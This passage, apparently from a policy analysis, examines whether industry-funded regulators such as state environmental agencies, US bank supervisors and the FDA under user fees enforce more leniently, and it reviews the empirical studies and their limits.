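Industry doesn't always resist higher fees, however. Officials in the EPA's north-western region wrote a letter warning that unless fees rose, a state's programme might fail and the EPA might have to take it over. They told the Inspector General that the letter won industry support and that this support persuaded the legislature. Firms waiting for permits may well prefer a properly staffed state office to a federal one.

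An agency can also be short of money when firms have paid their fees in full, because the legislature can divert the fees to other uses. The EPA found or heard that legislatures in Delaware, West Virginia and New Mexico had done this with Title V fees, for example to close a gap in the state budget.

### Do shortages reduce enforcement?

Fee revenue and staffing can fall together, as they did in North Carolina. Sorg (2025) reported for Inside Climate News that billable tons there dropped by 54 percent over a decade while staff fell by 19 percent. The state still had 300 Title V facilities to inspect. In 2024 the legislature raised the fee to help close the gap.

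Sorg was writing about a December 2025 report on cuts to state environmental agencies from the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group. The group found that North Carolina had made the largest staffing cuts of any state between 2010 and 2024, although a 2015 restructuring complicates the comparison. Legislatures also cut tax-funded posts, so such a ranking can't separate the effect of depending on fees from the effect of a smaller budget. Staff counts also don't measure how the remaining inspectors treated the firms they visited.

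Choi and Lee (2024), in *Diminishing Regulatory Capacity and Corporate Political Disengagement*, compared the number of employees that 19 state environmental agencies had money for with the number they employed between 2000 and 2019. The gap arises largely because people leave unexpectedly, often for better pay, so it is less likely than an ordinary budget cut to reflect a state's politics and gives a clearer estimate of how staffing affects enforcement.

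A typical increase in the staffing gap, 38 posts in agencies that average about a thousand, was associated with about 2.3 percent fewer state inspections at plants handling toxic chemicals. State enforcement actions did not change significantly. This suggests that an understaffed agency inspects somewhat less, whatever caused the shortage, but not that it becomes more forgiving of the violations it finds. Because the vacancies were in posts that legislatures had already funded, the study is only indirect evidence about what happens when fees fall.

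### The comparison nobody has made

States differ enough in how they fund their environmental agencies to allow a direct test of whether reliance on fees reduces enforcement. *Status of State Environmental Agency Budgets* (MacCartney and Henderson, 2025) compiles figures from 49 agencies for the Environmental Council of the States, the agencies' own association. In 2023, permit fees supplied 19.8 percent of the agencies' budgets overall, but 71.6 percent in Arizona and 0.7 percent in Nebraska.

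Those percentages measure dependence on fees too poorly to be compared with inspections or fines. Mississippi reported no permit-fee revenue for the survey, although it collected more than $4 million in Title V fees that year. Missouri and New Mexico counted their permit fees as "other" funding.

Changes in the fee share over time are just as misleading. Between 2020 and 2023, fees fell from 27.6 percent of the agencies' combined budgets to 19.8 percent, even though agencies collected 17 percent more in fees, because other funding grew faster. This was especially true of federal money, much of which passed through the agencies to local water projects. Funding for sewers did not make air inspectors in the same department less dependent on industry.

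A better test would look at the air programme alone. When a large coal plant closes, a state with a fixed rate per ton loses income, while Rhode Island's formula would spread the cost over the remaining facilities. Researchers could compare how inspections at the remaining facilities change under each kind of fee. A drop only in the fixed-rate states would suggest that charging a fixed rate weakens enforcement.

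Even that would not show whether weak enforcement came from a shortage of inspectors or a wish to please the companies paying the fees. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether an agency imposes smaller penalties for the same violation on facilities that contribute a large part of its budget. Large facilities also tend to be large employers with political allies, so the comparison would have to account for their influence. Nobody has randomly assigned agencies to different funding sources, as researchers did with private pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

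### Lower penalties from state agencies

The most detailed comparison of environmental penalties is *Enforcement Principles and Environmental Agencies* (Atlas, 2007), which analysed 6,048 hazardous waste penalties from 1986 to 1999. States imposed 4,978 of them and the EPA imposed 1,070. Atlas compared each of 32 states with the EPA regional office responsible for it, allowing for the seriousness, type and number of violations, the offender's record, and political and economic conditions.

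In 21 of the 32 states, penalties were significantly lower than the EPA's. The average state penalty was $30,718, which is 62 percent less than the $80,829 Atlas estimated the EPA would have imposed in the same cases. The difference in medians was larger in percentage terms, $7,868 against $27,399.

Atlas tested whether the gap arises because the EPA takes on the worst cases. Some states had not yet received authority to enforce parts of the law, so the EPA had to handle ordinary cases there as well as serious ones. Its penalties in those states were not significantly different from those it imposed when it stepped into a state that had authority, which suggests that its choice of cases does not explain the gap. However, the data lacked some facts that ought to affect a penalty, such as how many days a violation lasted and how far the offender cooperated.

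Atlas did not measure how any agency was funded, so the result does not show that industry funding caused the gap between the EPA and the states. The EPA is funded mostly by appropriations and many states rely partly on fees, but other differences could also explain the gap. States compete for employers. Twelve of them had lower maximum penalties than the federal government for at least part of the period, and some had no explicit power to take back what a firm had gained by breaking the law.

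Federal supervision may also affect how strictly states enforce. Four of the 11 states whose penalties were not significantly lower than the EPA's were in the agency's Chicago region, which had a reputation for stepping in when a state was too lenient.

In 20 of the 32 states, at least one pattern of party control was linked to the size of penalties. Most of these links were in the expected direction, with lower penalties where Democrats did not control both the governorship and the legislature. Atlas also found that, after adjusting for the other factors, the tax-funded EPA's average penalty fell by 51 percent after Republicans won Congress in 1994. EPA enforcement officials said at the time that Congress had directed the agency's budget in ways that left less for enforcement. This happened only once, so other changes in the same years could have contributed.

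### Donations to politicians

Stronger evidence of favourable treatment comes from close elections. Heitz, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, studied companies whose political committees had donated to candidates for Congress. Firms that donate differ from firms that don't, so the researchers looked only at races decided by five percentage points or less, where chance plays a large part in who wins. For each firm, they calculated the share of the candidates it backed in these races who won.

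The sample covers 4,805 firm-years. Firms averaged 0.42 EPA investigations and 0.24 penalties a year, most of them from state or local authorities. Firms whose candidates won received fewer and smaller penalties than firms whose candidates lost, even though they emitted about as much regulated pollution and the EPA investigated them about as often.

Cleaner plants or a shortage of inspectors can't easily explain that combination. It looks like leniency in deciding how to respond to violations, where officials have a lot of discretion. The effect was stronger when the politician belonged to the majority party, had seniority, or sat on a committee dealing with the environment or the EPA's funding. It was also stronger for firms that mattered more to the politician, such as those headquartered in the politician's state.

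The study is good evidence that industry money can soften enforcement without reaching the regulator. It fits Stigler's argument that firms obtain favourable regulation by supporting politicians. It cannot show what would happen if industry fees funded the EPA, because firms that supported winning candidates and firms that supported losing ones dealt with the same agencies under the same funding rules. A fee that Congress couldn't easily cut might have protected the EPA from some of this political pressure. But legislatures control many Title V fees, so a fee-funded state agency may still need the goodwill of the politicians firms support.

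### Two regulators funded by industry

The Alberta Energy Regulator oversees the Canadian province's oil, gas and coal industries and covers its costs with a levy on the companies. In 2019 Alberta's auditor general found that the regulator's executives had misused its money and staff on an outside venture to train other regulators. This was a serious failure of governance, but it did not obviously benefit the firms that paid the levy.

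Imperial Oil's Kearl oil sands mine is more relevant to leniency. Polluted water was found seeping from the site in 2022, and nearby Indigenous communities complained that for months neither the company nor the regulator had properly informed them. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the regulator's response in 2023 and concluded that staff had followed procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate. The regulator's board accepted the findings. The review covered communication and emergency response, and did not examine whether a levy had made the regulator too close to the industry.

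The Australian Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines Authority (APVMA) gets most of its income from application fees, annual charges and a levy on sales of the products it approves, so its income depends partly on how much pesticide firms sell. Similarly, a Title V agency's income depends on how much the firms it regulates pollute. In 2023 the law firm Clayton Utz reported that the APVMA tended to prefer educating firms to using its enforcement powers, and raised concerns about industry capture. Some of the APVMA's safety reviews of older chemicals had been running for nearly two decades. The chair and chief executive resigned, and the government commissioned Ken Matthews, a former senior official, to conduct a second review.

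The service-target explanation would predict slow reviews of old products. A company with a new pesticide will complain if a decision comes late, while the makers of an old one have no reason to hurry a review that might end in a ban. But the APVMA had also lost many experienced staff when the government moved it from Canberra to the town of Armidale, and a tax-funded agency would have suffered from that too. Without a similar taxpayer-funded regulator for comparison, nobody can say how much of the delay industry funding caused.

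## Do bank supervisors go easier on the banks that fund them?

State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many of the same American banks. The states charge these banks for supervision, but the federal agencies that share the work do not. Any effect of industry funding is therefore easier to detect in banking than in environmental protection, where two agencies seldom take turns inspecting the same plant. State examiners are clearly more lenient than federal ones, but the evidence that fees are the reason is much weaker.

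### Who pays for bank supervision

An American bank needs a charter, or licence to operate, which it can get from the federal government or a state. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) grants national charters and supervises the banks that hold them. A state bank is supervised by its state banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

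*Challenges to the Dual Banking System* (Blair and Kushmeider, 2006) explains why a national charter generally costs more than a state charter for a bank of the same size. National banks pay an assessment to the OCC, and state banks pay one to their state. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve bear a substantial part of the cost of supervising state banks but don't charge them for it. The FDIC uses its insurance funds, and the Federal Reserve relies mainly on interest from the securities it holds.

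Banks also fund the FDIC, through premiums for deposit insurance. But a bank that switches from a state charter to a national one keeps its insurance, so the FDIC loses no premiums. A worse rating can even raise a bank's premium.

The OCC has long disliked this arrangement. OCC (2001) complained that the federal subsidy to state banks gives banks a financial reason to avoid or give up a national charter, and makes supervisors compete on price instead of quality. The agency was arguing for its own income, but its description of the incentive is hard to dispute.

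### What a supervisor loses when a large bank leaves

A hypothetical state banking department charges each bank $100 a year for every $1 million of its assets. It supervises one large bank with $30 billion in assets and 99 smaller ones with $70 billion between them. The large bank pays $3 million and the others pay $7 million, so the department has $10 million to spend.

If the large bank takes a national charter, the department loses 30 percent of its income. Not having to examine that bank might save $1 million, but the department would still be $2 million short. To fill the gap, it would have to raise the other banks' assessments by about 29 percent. A bank with $700 million in assets would pay $90,000 instead of $70,000.

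The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also spreads its costs over the remaining payers when a reactor closes, but reactor owners, unlike banks, have no other regulator to go to. According to a letter to American Banker, raising assessments to cover a shortfall might only encourage more banks to leave.

A small bank has much less leverage. One with $100 million in assets would pay this department $10,000, or 0.1 percent of its budget. If supervisors are lenient because they fear losing fees, they should be most lenient with their largest banks.

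### Two examiners for the same bank

Simply comparing the ratings of state and national banks would be misleading, because banks choose their charters. A risky bank might pick the supervisor it expects to be more lenient, or a careful bank might pick the cheaper one.

The Riegle Act of 1994 made a better comparison possible. To reduce paperwork, it led federal agencies to accept a state examination in place of every other federal one. State and federal examiners now alternate at most state banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare how state and federal examiners rate the same bank. The detailed figures below come from an earlier version of the paper (2013).

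Each examination ends with a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

A schedule determines whether federal or state examiners visit a bank next, so federal examiners are no more likely to arrive when a bank is doing badly. Over many banks and examinations, a gap between federal and state scores should therefore reflect the examiners' strictness rather than the banks' condition. The comparison also removes the effects of a bank's permanent characteristics, such as its location or line of business.

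The study covers 1996 to 2010. Only banks with a score of 1 or 2 take part in the rotation, and most are small. In 1996, banks that the states shared with the FDIC averaged $95 million in assets, and those they shared with the Federal Reserve averaged $160 million. If state and federal examiners were equally strict, each would account for about half of the score changes in either direction.

| Who alternates | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
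|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve and states | 73% | 35% |
| FDIC and states | 60% | 46% |
| All banks in the rotation | 62% | 45% |

Federal examiners made 69 percent of the downgrades to a score of 3 or worse, which signal real concern. The gap appeared in all six parts of the rating and was widest for management, where examiners probably have the most discretion.

The FDIC has its own reason to be strict, because its insurance fund pays when a bank fails. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Federal Reserve doesn't insure deposits and its examiners made an even larger share of the downgrades.

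The difference at a typical examination is smaller than "twice as often" may suggest, because most examinations leave the score unchanged. When the rotation began with a federal examination, that examination worsened the score by an average of 0.07 points, and the state examination that followed improved it by 0.05.

After a federal examination, banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital, although their lending did not grow more slowly. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. If banks were preparing for a stricter examination, the ratings understate how much stricter the federal examiners were.

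The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS 2012) rejected the study in a letter about its January 2012 version. It objected that state and federal examiners talk constantly, often attend the same meetings with a bank, and agree on the score in joint examinations. This is a fair description of supervision, but it doesn't explain the result. If both agencies influence every score, state and federal scores should differ less than the examiners' own opinions do.

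CSBS had a better point about the upgrades. In the version it read, the FDIC was more likely than the states both to downgrade and to upgrade, which looks more like a tendency to change ratings than strictness. In the 2013 version, the states made only slightly more of the upgrades at FDIC banks, 54 percent against 46, so the evidence on upgrades is weaker than the evidence on downgrades.

CSBS also denied that the harsher score was necessarily right. State examiners know the local economy and can press a bank to fix a problem without downgrading it. Two of the four economists worked at Federal Reserve banks when they wrote the version CSBS criticised, so they were partly judging their own employer. Whether the states were too soft or the federal agencies too hard depends on what happened to the banks afterwards.

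### Did the softer ratings do harm?

Agarwal and colleagues found that the gap between federal and state scores was about 40 percent wider in states whose bank failure rate was one standard deviation higher. In states with wide gaps, banks also repaid less of the government's 2008 rescue money, and the FDIC sold failed banks' assets at bigger discounts.

A local recession could produce the same pattern by itself, because it makes banks fail and may also make state examiners reluctant to add to the damage. So the economists also looked at individual banks. A bank whose federal scores had been unusually harsh compared with its state scores was about 40 percent more likely to become a "problem bank" later. This held after they allowed for the bank's average past score and for how much the two examiners disagreed in either direction.

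That result is more convincing, but it still depends partly on the examiners, because a problem bank is one that they score at 4 or 5. Bank failures were too rare to use as the outcome instead. The economists don't claim to have shown that leniency caused failures, and they add that the best number of problem banks isn't zero, because some risk-taking is useful.

Before the rotation began, state banks faced both examiners in every cycle. Once the two began to alternate, these banks' scores improved and their reported bad loans fell, compared with similar national banks and savings banks. Seeing the stricter examiner half as often seems to have made supervision softer overall.

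### Why are state examiners softer?

State and federal examiners differ in many ways besides who pays them, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at where the gap between them was widest. Each row below shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference.

| Where | How much wider the gap was |
|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | About 50% |
| Larger banks | About 30% |
| Fewer state examiners leaving for jobs in finance | About 25% |
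| Slower growth in local house prices | About 20% |
| Less state spending on training examiners | About 10% |

Unemployment had the largest effect, which suggests that state supervisors hesitate to crack down when local jobs and lending are at risk. This counts against fees as the main explanation, because a bank's fees depend on its assets, not on local unemployment. A department might worry more about losing a fee-paying bank during a recession, but concern for the local economy is the simpler explanation.

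Examiners' skill also seems to matter. States that had more experienced examiners or spent more on training were closer to the federal agencies. The economists treat moves into private finance as another sign of able examiners. On that reading, the results contradict the "revolving door" idea that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. But the measure of these moves comes from CVs on a networking website and may partly reflect how many finance jobs a state has.

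Both the January 2012 and 2013 versions of *Inconsistent Regulators* report a gap between state and federal examiners, but they explain it differently. The 2012 abstract said that regulatory capture could explain some of the differences between states. General measures of corruption, such as convictions of public officials, did not predict soft ratings, and the 2013 version concludes that there is "no support for the corruption hypothesis".

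Neither conclusion settles the question about fees, because a supervisor can protect its budget without anyone taking a bribe or seeking a job at a bank. The economists tested fees separately. They had no data on what each state charged, so they used bank size as a proxy, since fees rise with a bank's assets. They found that states were especially lenient toward larger banks.

That is what we would expect if supervisors feared losing a payer. However, larger banks also employ more people, are harder to understand, and can more easily afford to change charter. Agarwal and colleagues say the result fits all of these explanations. They also note that some states may put the assessments into the general budget instead of the banking department's, which would weaken the incentive.

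Two other facts make fees look less important. The banks where the gap appears are mostly very small, and losing the assessment from a bank with $95 million in assets would have little effect on a department's budget. States with smaller supervisory budgets relative to the assets they oversaw were also not systematically more lenient. At the patent office, by contrast, the bias towards granting patents was stronger when money was short.

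One result points the other way. When the economists added national banks and savings banks to the sample, they could also compare the OCC and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), both funded by assessments. After they allowed for permanent differences between banks and for the date, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were still stricter than the state supervisors, but the OCC and the OTS were not significantly different from the states. The supervisors that charged for examinations were therefore more like one another than like the two that didn't. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison depends on banks that chose to change charter, and the economists decline to draw conclusions from it.

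Politics may also explain part of the gap. *Inconsistent Regulators* found more lenient examiners in states where the legislature helps control the banking department's money, although the link disappeared after controlling for other factors. *Political Incentives for Regulatory Forbearance*, a doctoral thesis at the University of California, San Diego, found that state banks pay more to raise money where a political appointee heads the supervisor, apparently because investors trust the supervision less. The difference grew before elections for governor, and these banks were unusually likely to fail just after one. This timing suggests that some supervisors put off closing banks until after the election, and assessments wouldn't explain it because they don't follow the electoral calendar.

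### Separating fees from size

Researchers can use a fee schedule to separate the effect of fees from the effect of bank size. Suppose a supervisor charges $100 per $1 million on a bank's first $1 billion of assets and $50 per $1 million above that. A bank's complexity and local employment should rise smoothly as it grows past $1 billion, but its fee starts to rise half as fast. If leniency also starts to rise more slowly at that point, fees are the likely reason.

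The test works only if nothing else changes at the same bank size. This may not hold, because other rules also use size thresholds. In 2010, for example, the threshold between 12-month and 18-month examination cycles for state banks was $500 million, and the FDIC examined banks independently of the states only if they were below $250 million.

Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, directly examined the question of fees, but the paper is unpublished. According to Kisin's CV, which has entries up to 2019, the journal Management Science had asked for a revision. In August 2025 Manela's *Working papers* page still listed the paper, under the heading "Not so working papers". It would be unwise to rest a conclusion on a paper that has gone more than a decade without publication, though it isn't necessarily wrong. There seems to be no published study that examines the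 question as directly.

### Do banks leave to find a softer supervisor?

Supervisors have reason to fear losing a bank only if strict supervision makes banks more likely to leave. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Rosen and by Rezende suggesting that banks change charters, merge or relocate to find softer supervisors. In their own data, states with softer state examiners had more new state banks, including banks that moved in. Soft supervision may have attracted those banks, or something else about those states may explain both.

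Banks have other reasons to switch. State charters are cheaper and simpler to apply for, while banks that want branches in many states tend to prefer a national charter. Chase Manhattan took a state charter in 1995, and its successor, JPMorgan Chase, returned to a national one in 2004. Butler and Macey, in *The Myth of Competition in the Dual Banking System*, dispute that the two systems compete. Among the banks in the rotation, charter changes were rare and were unrelated to whether a state or federal examiner was in charge at the time.

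If banks leave mainly to save money, supervisors have a reason to keep costs down rather than to be lenient. They might employ fewer examiners or pay them less. That could still weaken supervision, but a strict examiner would no longer put the department's income at risk.

Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, is the clearest case of a firm switching supervisors to escape scrutiny. According to the government's inquiry into the financial crisis, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, the OCC was examining Countrywide's property appraisals more closely. The Federal Reserve disliked its "option" mortgages, which let borrowers choose how much to pay each month. In 2007 Countrywide moved to the OTS, the federal supervisor of savings banks.

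The episode shows that a firm can shop for a supervisor, and that the OCC was strict enough to lose a large payer even though it depended on assessments. The OTS's motives are less clear. It could have been lenient because it wanted the income or because it thought the loans were sound.

The OTS already supervised Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets that must have been one of its biggest payers. Tung and Henderson (2012) report in *Paying Bank Examiners for Performance* that examiners spent more than 100,000 hours there in the three years before it failed in 2008. The examiners found serious problems, yet the bank kept a rating of "fundamentally sound" until six days before it failed. The OTS didn't formally track whether the bank had acted on their recommendations.

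That fits the funding explanation, but Tung and Henderson blame the way governments pay examiners. An examiner on a fixed salary gains nothing by confronting a bank and may face angry executives, nervous superiors and a congressional hearing. Many examiners also work every day at the bank they supervise, an arrangement that proposals for embedded AI evaluators use as a model. These examiners may come to see things as the bank's managers do. Such pressures don't depend on assessments, but they also don't explain why the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, whose examiners were also salaried, were stricter than the states.

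In November 2008, the government was deciding whether to rescue Citigroup, whose national banks were among the largest the OCC supervised. They were running out of cash and the OCC was close to having to shut them, yet it still scored their liquidity at 3, the middle of the scale. CSBS quotes FDIC minutes in which Sheila Bair, the FDIC's chairman, asked how that could be. The head of the OCC replied that the score anticipated the rescue, and Bair answered that the FDIC did not rate other banks that way. The OCC may have been protecting a large source of its fees, but it also had strong reason to avoid starting a panic.

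A later review, GAO's *Large Bank Supervision*, found that the OCC's rules on documenting its decisions might not fully protect it from capture by large banks. The OCC accepted one of GAO's nine recommendations, rejected five and took no position on the other three.

After the crisis, Congress abolished the OTS, the supervisor Countrywide had chosen, and in 2011 the OCC took over the supervision of federal savings banks. Many small institutions reportedly switched to state charters soon afterwards. Banks can still choose between a state and a national charter, and a bank that switches takes its assessment fees with it.

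## Have user fees made drug regulators more lenient?

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and it can't switch regulators the way a bank can by changing its charter. Drug companies have helped pay for the FDA's reviews since 1992. Reviews have become much faster, and disputed evidence suggests that the deadlines attached to the fees have let more safety problems through. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether the FDA is more lenient because it depends on the companies' money.

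### What drug companies get for their fees

In 1991 the FDA took an average of 33 months to review a new drug, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Patient groups and drug companies both wanted faster decisions, and Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA). A company pays one fee when it submits an application, which is a user fee in the strict sense, and annual fees for products it already sells, which are a levy. Congress later extended the model to generic drugs and medical devices, and some proposals would fund the verification of AI systems in the same way.

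In return for the money, the FDA promised to decide on 90 percent of applications by a deadline. The deadline is six months for "priority" drugs, which treat a disease that has no satisfactory therapy or improve significantly on existing treatments. For other drugs, it was 12 months until 1997 and has been 10 months since. The FDA can meet the deadline by either approving or refusing a drug. No law forces it to decide on time, but if it often missed its deadlines, Congress and the industry might not renew the fees.

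User fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA expected to spend on reviewing new drugs in 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In fiscal 2014, drug companies paid $760 million, more than 60 percent of what the agency's drug centre spent on reviews, according to the consumer publication *Worst Pills, Best Pills* (2014). The law requires the fees to supplement the money Congress appropriates, not replace it.

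The FDA loses little by refusing any one drug. It calculates its rates each year from its resources and the number of applications it expects, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. Like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, it can therefore charge each payer more when there are fewer payers. The bigger risk for the FDA is losing the whole programme, because the act expires every five years.

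The fee could therefore affect reviews in three ways, which critics and defenders of the FDA often run together.

| Effect of the fee | What it should change | Could tax money do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | Faster reviews, with no less care | Yes, if Congress appropriated as much |
| Tighter deadlines | A rush of approvals just before the deadline, with more mistakes among them | Yes, if Congress set the same deadlines |
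| Dependence on the payer | Softer decisions at any stage of a review, especially for big payers or shortly before a renewal | No |

### More reviewers

Staffing explains much of the increase in speed. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications that companies submitted between 1977 and 2000, a period that included 15 years without fees. Review times were 3.3 months shorter for each additional 100 FDA staff. The amount of funding for staff appeared to matter much more than its source.

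The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. If every 100 extra staff cut review time by 3.3 months, about 420 more people would account for the whole fall. The FDA's drug centre grew by far more than that over a longer period, from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, though not all of them reviewed drugs. This rough calculation suggests that Congress could have achieved much of the speedup if it had been willing to spend the same amount of tax money instead of user fees.

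Large companies get their drugs approved faster than small ones, but favouritism towards the biggest payers doesn't seem to be the main reason. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) tested capture against other explanations using 766 new drugs from 1979 to 2000. They concluded that large firms had an advantage mainly because reviewers knew them from earlier applications and because the FDA favoured the first drugs to treat a given disease. Familiarity is a fairly innocent explanation, since a reviewer who knows how a company presents its data can work faster. It could also produce the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues described in auditors, but that bias wouldn't depend on fees.

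### Approvals just before the deadline

In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) examined whether drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were less safe. They counted a drug as having a safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, a prominent notice of a severe risk. In the version published in March 2008, 14 percent of the near-deadline drugs had such a problem, compared with 3 percent of the others.

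The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. In July, Carpenter admitted he had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records were missing many too. The corrected figures, for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, were 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others.

Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Four or five missing warnings would roughly account for the rise from 3 percent to 5 among the other drugs. The two sides also seem to have counted deadlines differently. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the FDA, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In Carpenter's corrected data, only 28 percent of drugs were approved near it.

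In a later study with more data, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008, adjusting for the size of the FDA's staff. They estimated that priority drugs still under review were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had dropped almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

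For other drugs, approvals peaked in month 12 when the deadline was twelve months. After the deadline moved to ten months, approvals in month 10 became much more common. The change in deadline very likely caused this shift.

The researchers then compared 337 drugs from the fee period. Those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. If 5 percent of other drugs eventually received a warning, for example, about 15 percent of the near-deadline drugs would. The comparison adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of existing drugs for the same disease and the company's record of approvals.

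One objection is that difficult applications take longer, so risky drugs would end up near the deadline even if reviewers took equal care with all of them. Carpenter and colleagues also compared the near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992, and found a similar pattern. This only partly answers the objection, because if a deadline brings forward difficult cases that used to take 15 months, the drugs approved in the tenth month will be riskier than before.

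Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli raised a more serious challenge in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported clear errors in the 2012 data and said that the analysis left out obvious variables. When they corrected both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the first study and Carpenter was defending his own finding. The bunching of approvals before deadlines is well established, but the effect on safety is much less certain because the evidence comes from so few drugs that a handful of corrections can make the effect disappear.

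Even if the safety effect is real, it may come from labels that needed improvement on drugs that deserved approval, rather than from approving drugs that a tax-funded agency would refuse. The 2012 study covered only drugs that the FDA approved, so it could not measure how often the agency refused. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion, including how to warn doctors and patients about risks. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that patient groups, and perhaps the companies themselves, lost out as a result.

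### Faster reviews and adverse reactions

Mary Olson of Tulane University looked at the length of the whole review, which avoided the argument over which drugs were near a deadline. Her 2008 study covered 310 drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. The FDA received 96,751 reports of serious adverse reactions to these drugs, including 17,797 deaths, within two years of their approval. AHRQ, the federal agency that partly funded the study, summarizes the main results in *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*.

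Olson found that a review ten months shorter was associated with 12 percent more reported serious reactions and 11 percent more reported deaths, after adjusting for how widely patients used each drug, how novel it was and what it treated. Average review times fell by about 14 months over the period, which at that rate would correspond to about 17 percent more serious reactions. However, the drug may not have caused a reported reaction, and the FDA may have reviewed some drugs faster because the patients were very ill.

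Olson also tested whether the fee programme affected adverse reactions apart from speeding up reviews. Once she allowed for review time, the programme had little association with them. This is the best available evidence on whether relying on companies' fees makes reviewers more lenient. If reviewers were also softening their judgements to please the companies, drugs reviewed under the programme should have caused more reactions than other drugs with equally long reviews. But adverse reactions measure only safety, so Olson's data wouldn't reveal leniency towards harmless drugs that barely work.

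Faster reviews can increase adverse drug reactions in the United States even if the FDA reviews applications as carefully as before. In 1992, other countries were first to approve 70 percent of new medicines, but the United States is now first for about 70 percent, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). When a drug has already been on sale abroad for two years, doctors there may discover its dangers before Americans take it. Americans lose that protection when the United States approves a drug first.

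The evidence on drug withdrawals is more reassuring than the evidence on adverse reactions. Austin cites a 2005 analysis by Ernst Berndt and colleagues that found approval times fell as the FDA came to rely on fees, with no statistically significant evidence that safety declined. But withdrawals are rare, so a study could easily miss a moderate increase.

### Did the public gain?

Earlier access to drugs also saves lives. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the value of the whole fee programme. They put the gain at $7 billion to $20 billion for consumers and $7 billion to $11 billion for drug companies, which together they equated to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years of life were lost because of drugs that the FDA approved under the programme and that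 companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

The life-year figures equal the combined gain divided by $100,000, so they appear to include the companies' profits. At the same rate, the gain to consumers alone would be 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, still more than the estimated loss. The estimated loss is high in some respects, because it attributes every withdrawal to the programme and assumes that nobody benefited from the withdrawn drugs. But it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, so the total harm could be higher.

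Philipson and Sun estimate a narrower margin, with gains of $18 billion to $31 billion and a safety cost of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Both comparisons favour the fee programme over the slow FDA that came before it, but they don't show whether fees were better than equal tax funding with the same deadlines. They suggest that the public may have benefited even if the FDA became somewhat more lenient, because the old agency kept useful drugs from patients for too long.

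### Has the FDA lowered its standards of evidence?

The FDA could also become more lenient by accepting weaker evidence from companies. Studies of deadlines would not detect this, because the lower standard would apply to early and late approvals alike.

POGO, a group that monitors the US government, reported that one of the earlier user-fee renewal agreements moved the FDA towards considering evidence other than controlled clinical trials, which are the most reliable and expensive kind. A critic told POGO that the fees had tilted the agency towards industry. David Kessler, the former commissioner who helped establish the fees, thought the FDA was stronger on balance but warned that "subtle biases" could creep in.

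More than half of the applications filed since 2020 had at least one special designation, an FDA official said at a meeting that RAPS covered. These designations include priority review, which commits the FDA only to a faster review, and accelerated approval, which lets a drug onto the market on early signs that it works. The figure is little evidence of the effect of fees, because Congress wrote several of these designations into law and patients with few treatment options often want them.

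Wolfe, who founded the health research group at the consumer organisation Public Citizen, concluded that the fee programme had probably affected approvals, both through the money and through the changes in law, regulation and attitudes that came with each renewal. That seems fair, and it makes the effect of the money very hard to isolate. Researchers could compare the evidence that the FDA required before and after Congress introduced fees for devices and for generic drugs. But those fees also paid for more staff and came with performance goals, so the comparison would not separate the effect of industry funding from the effects of those changes.

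### Europe, Britain and Australia

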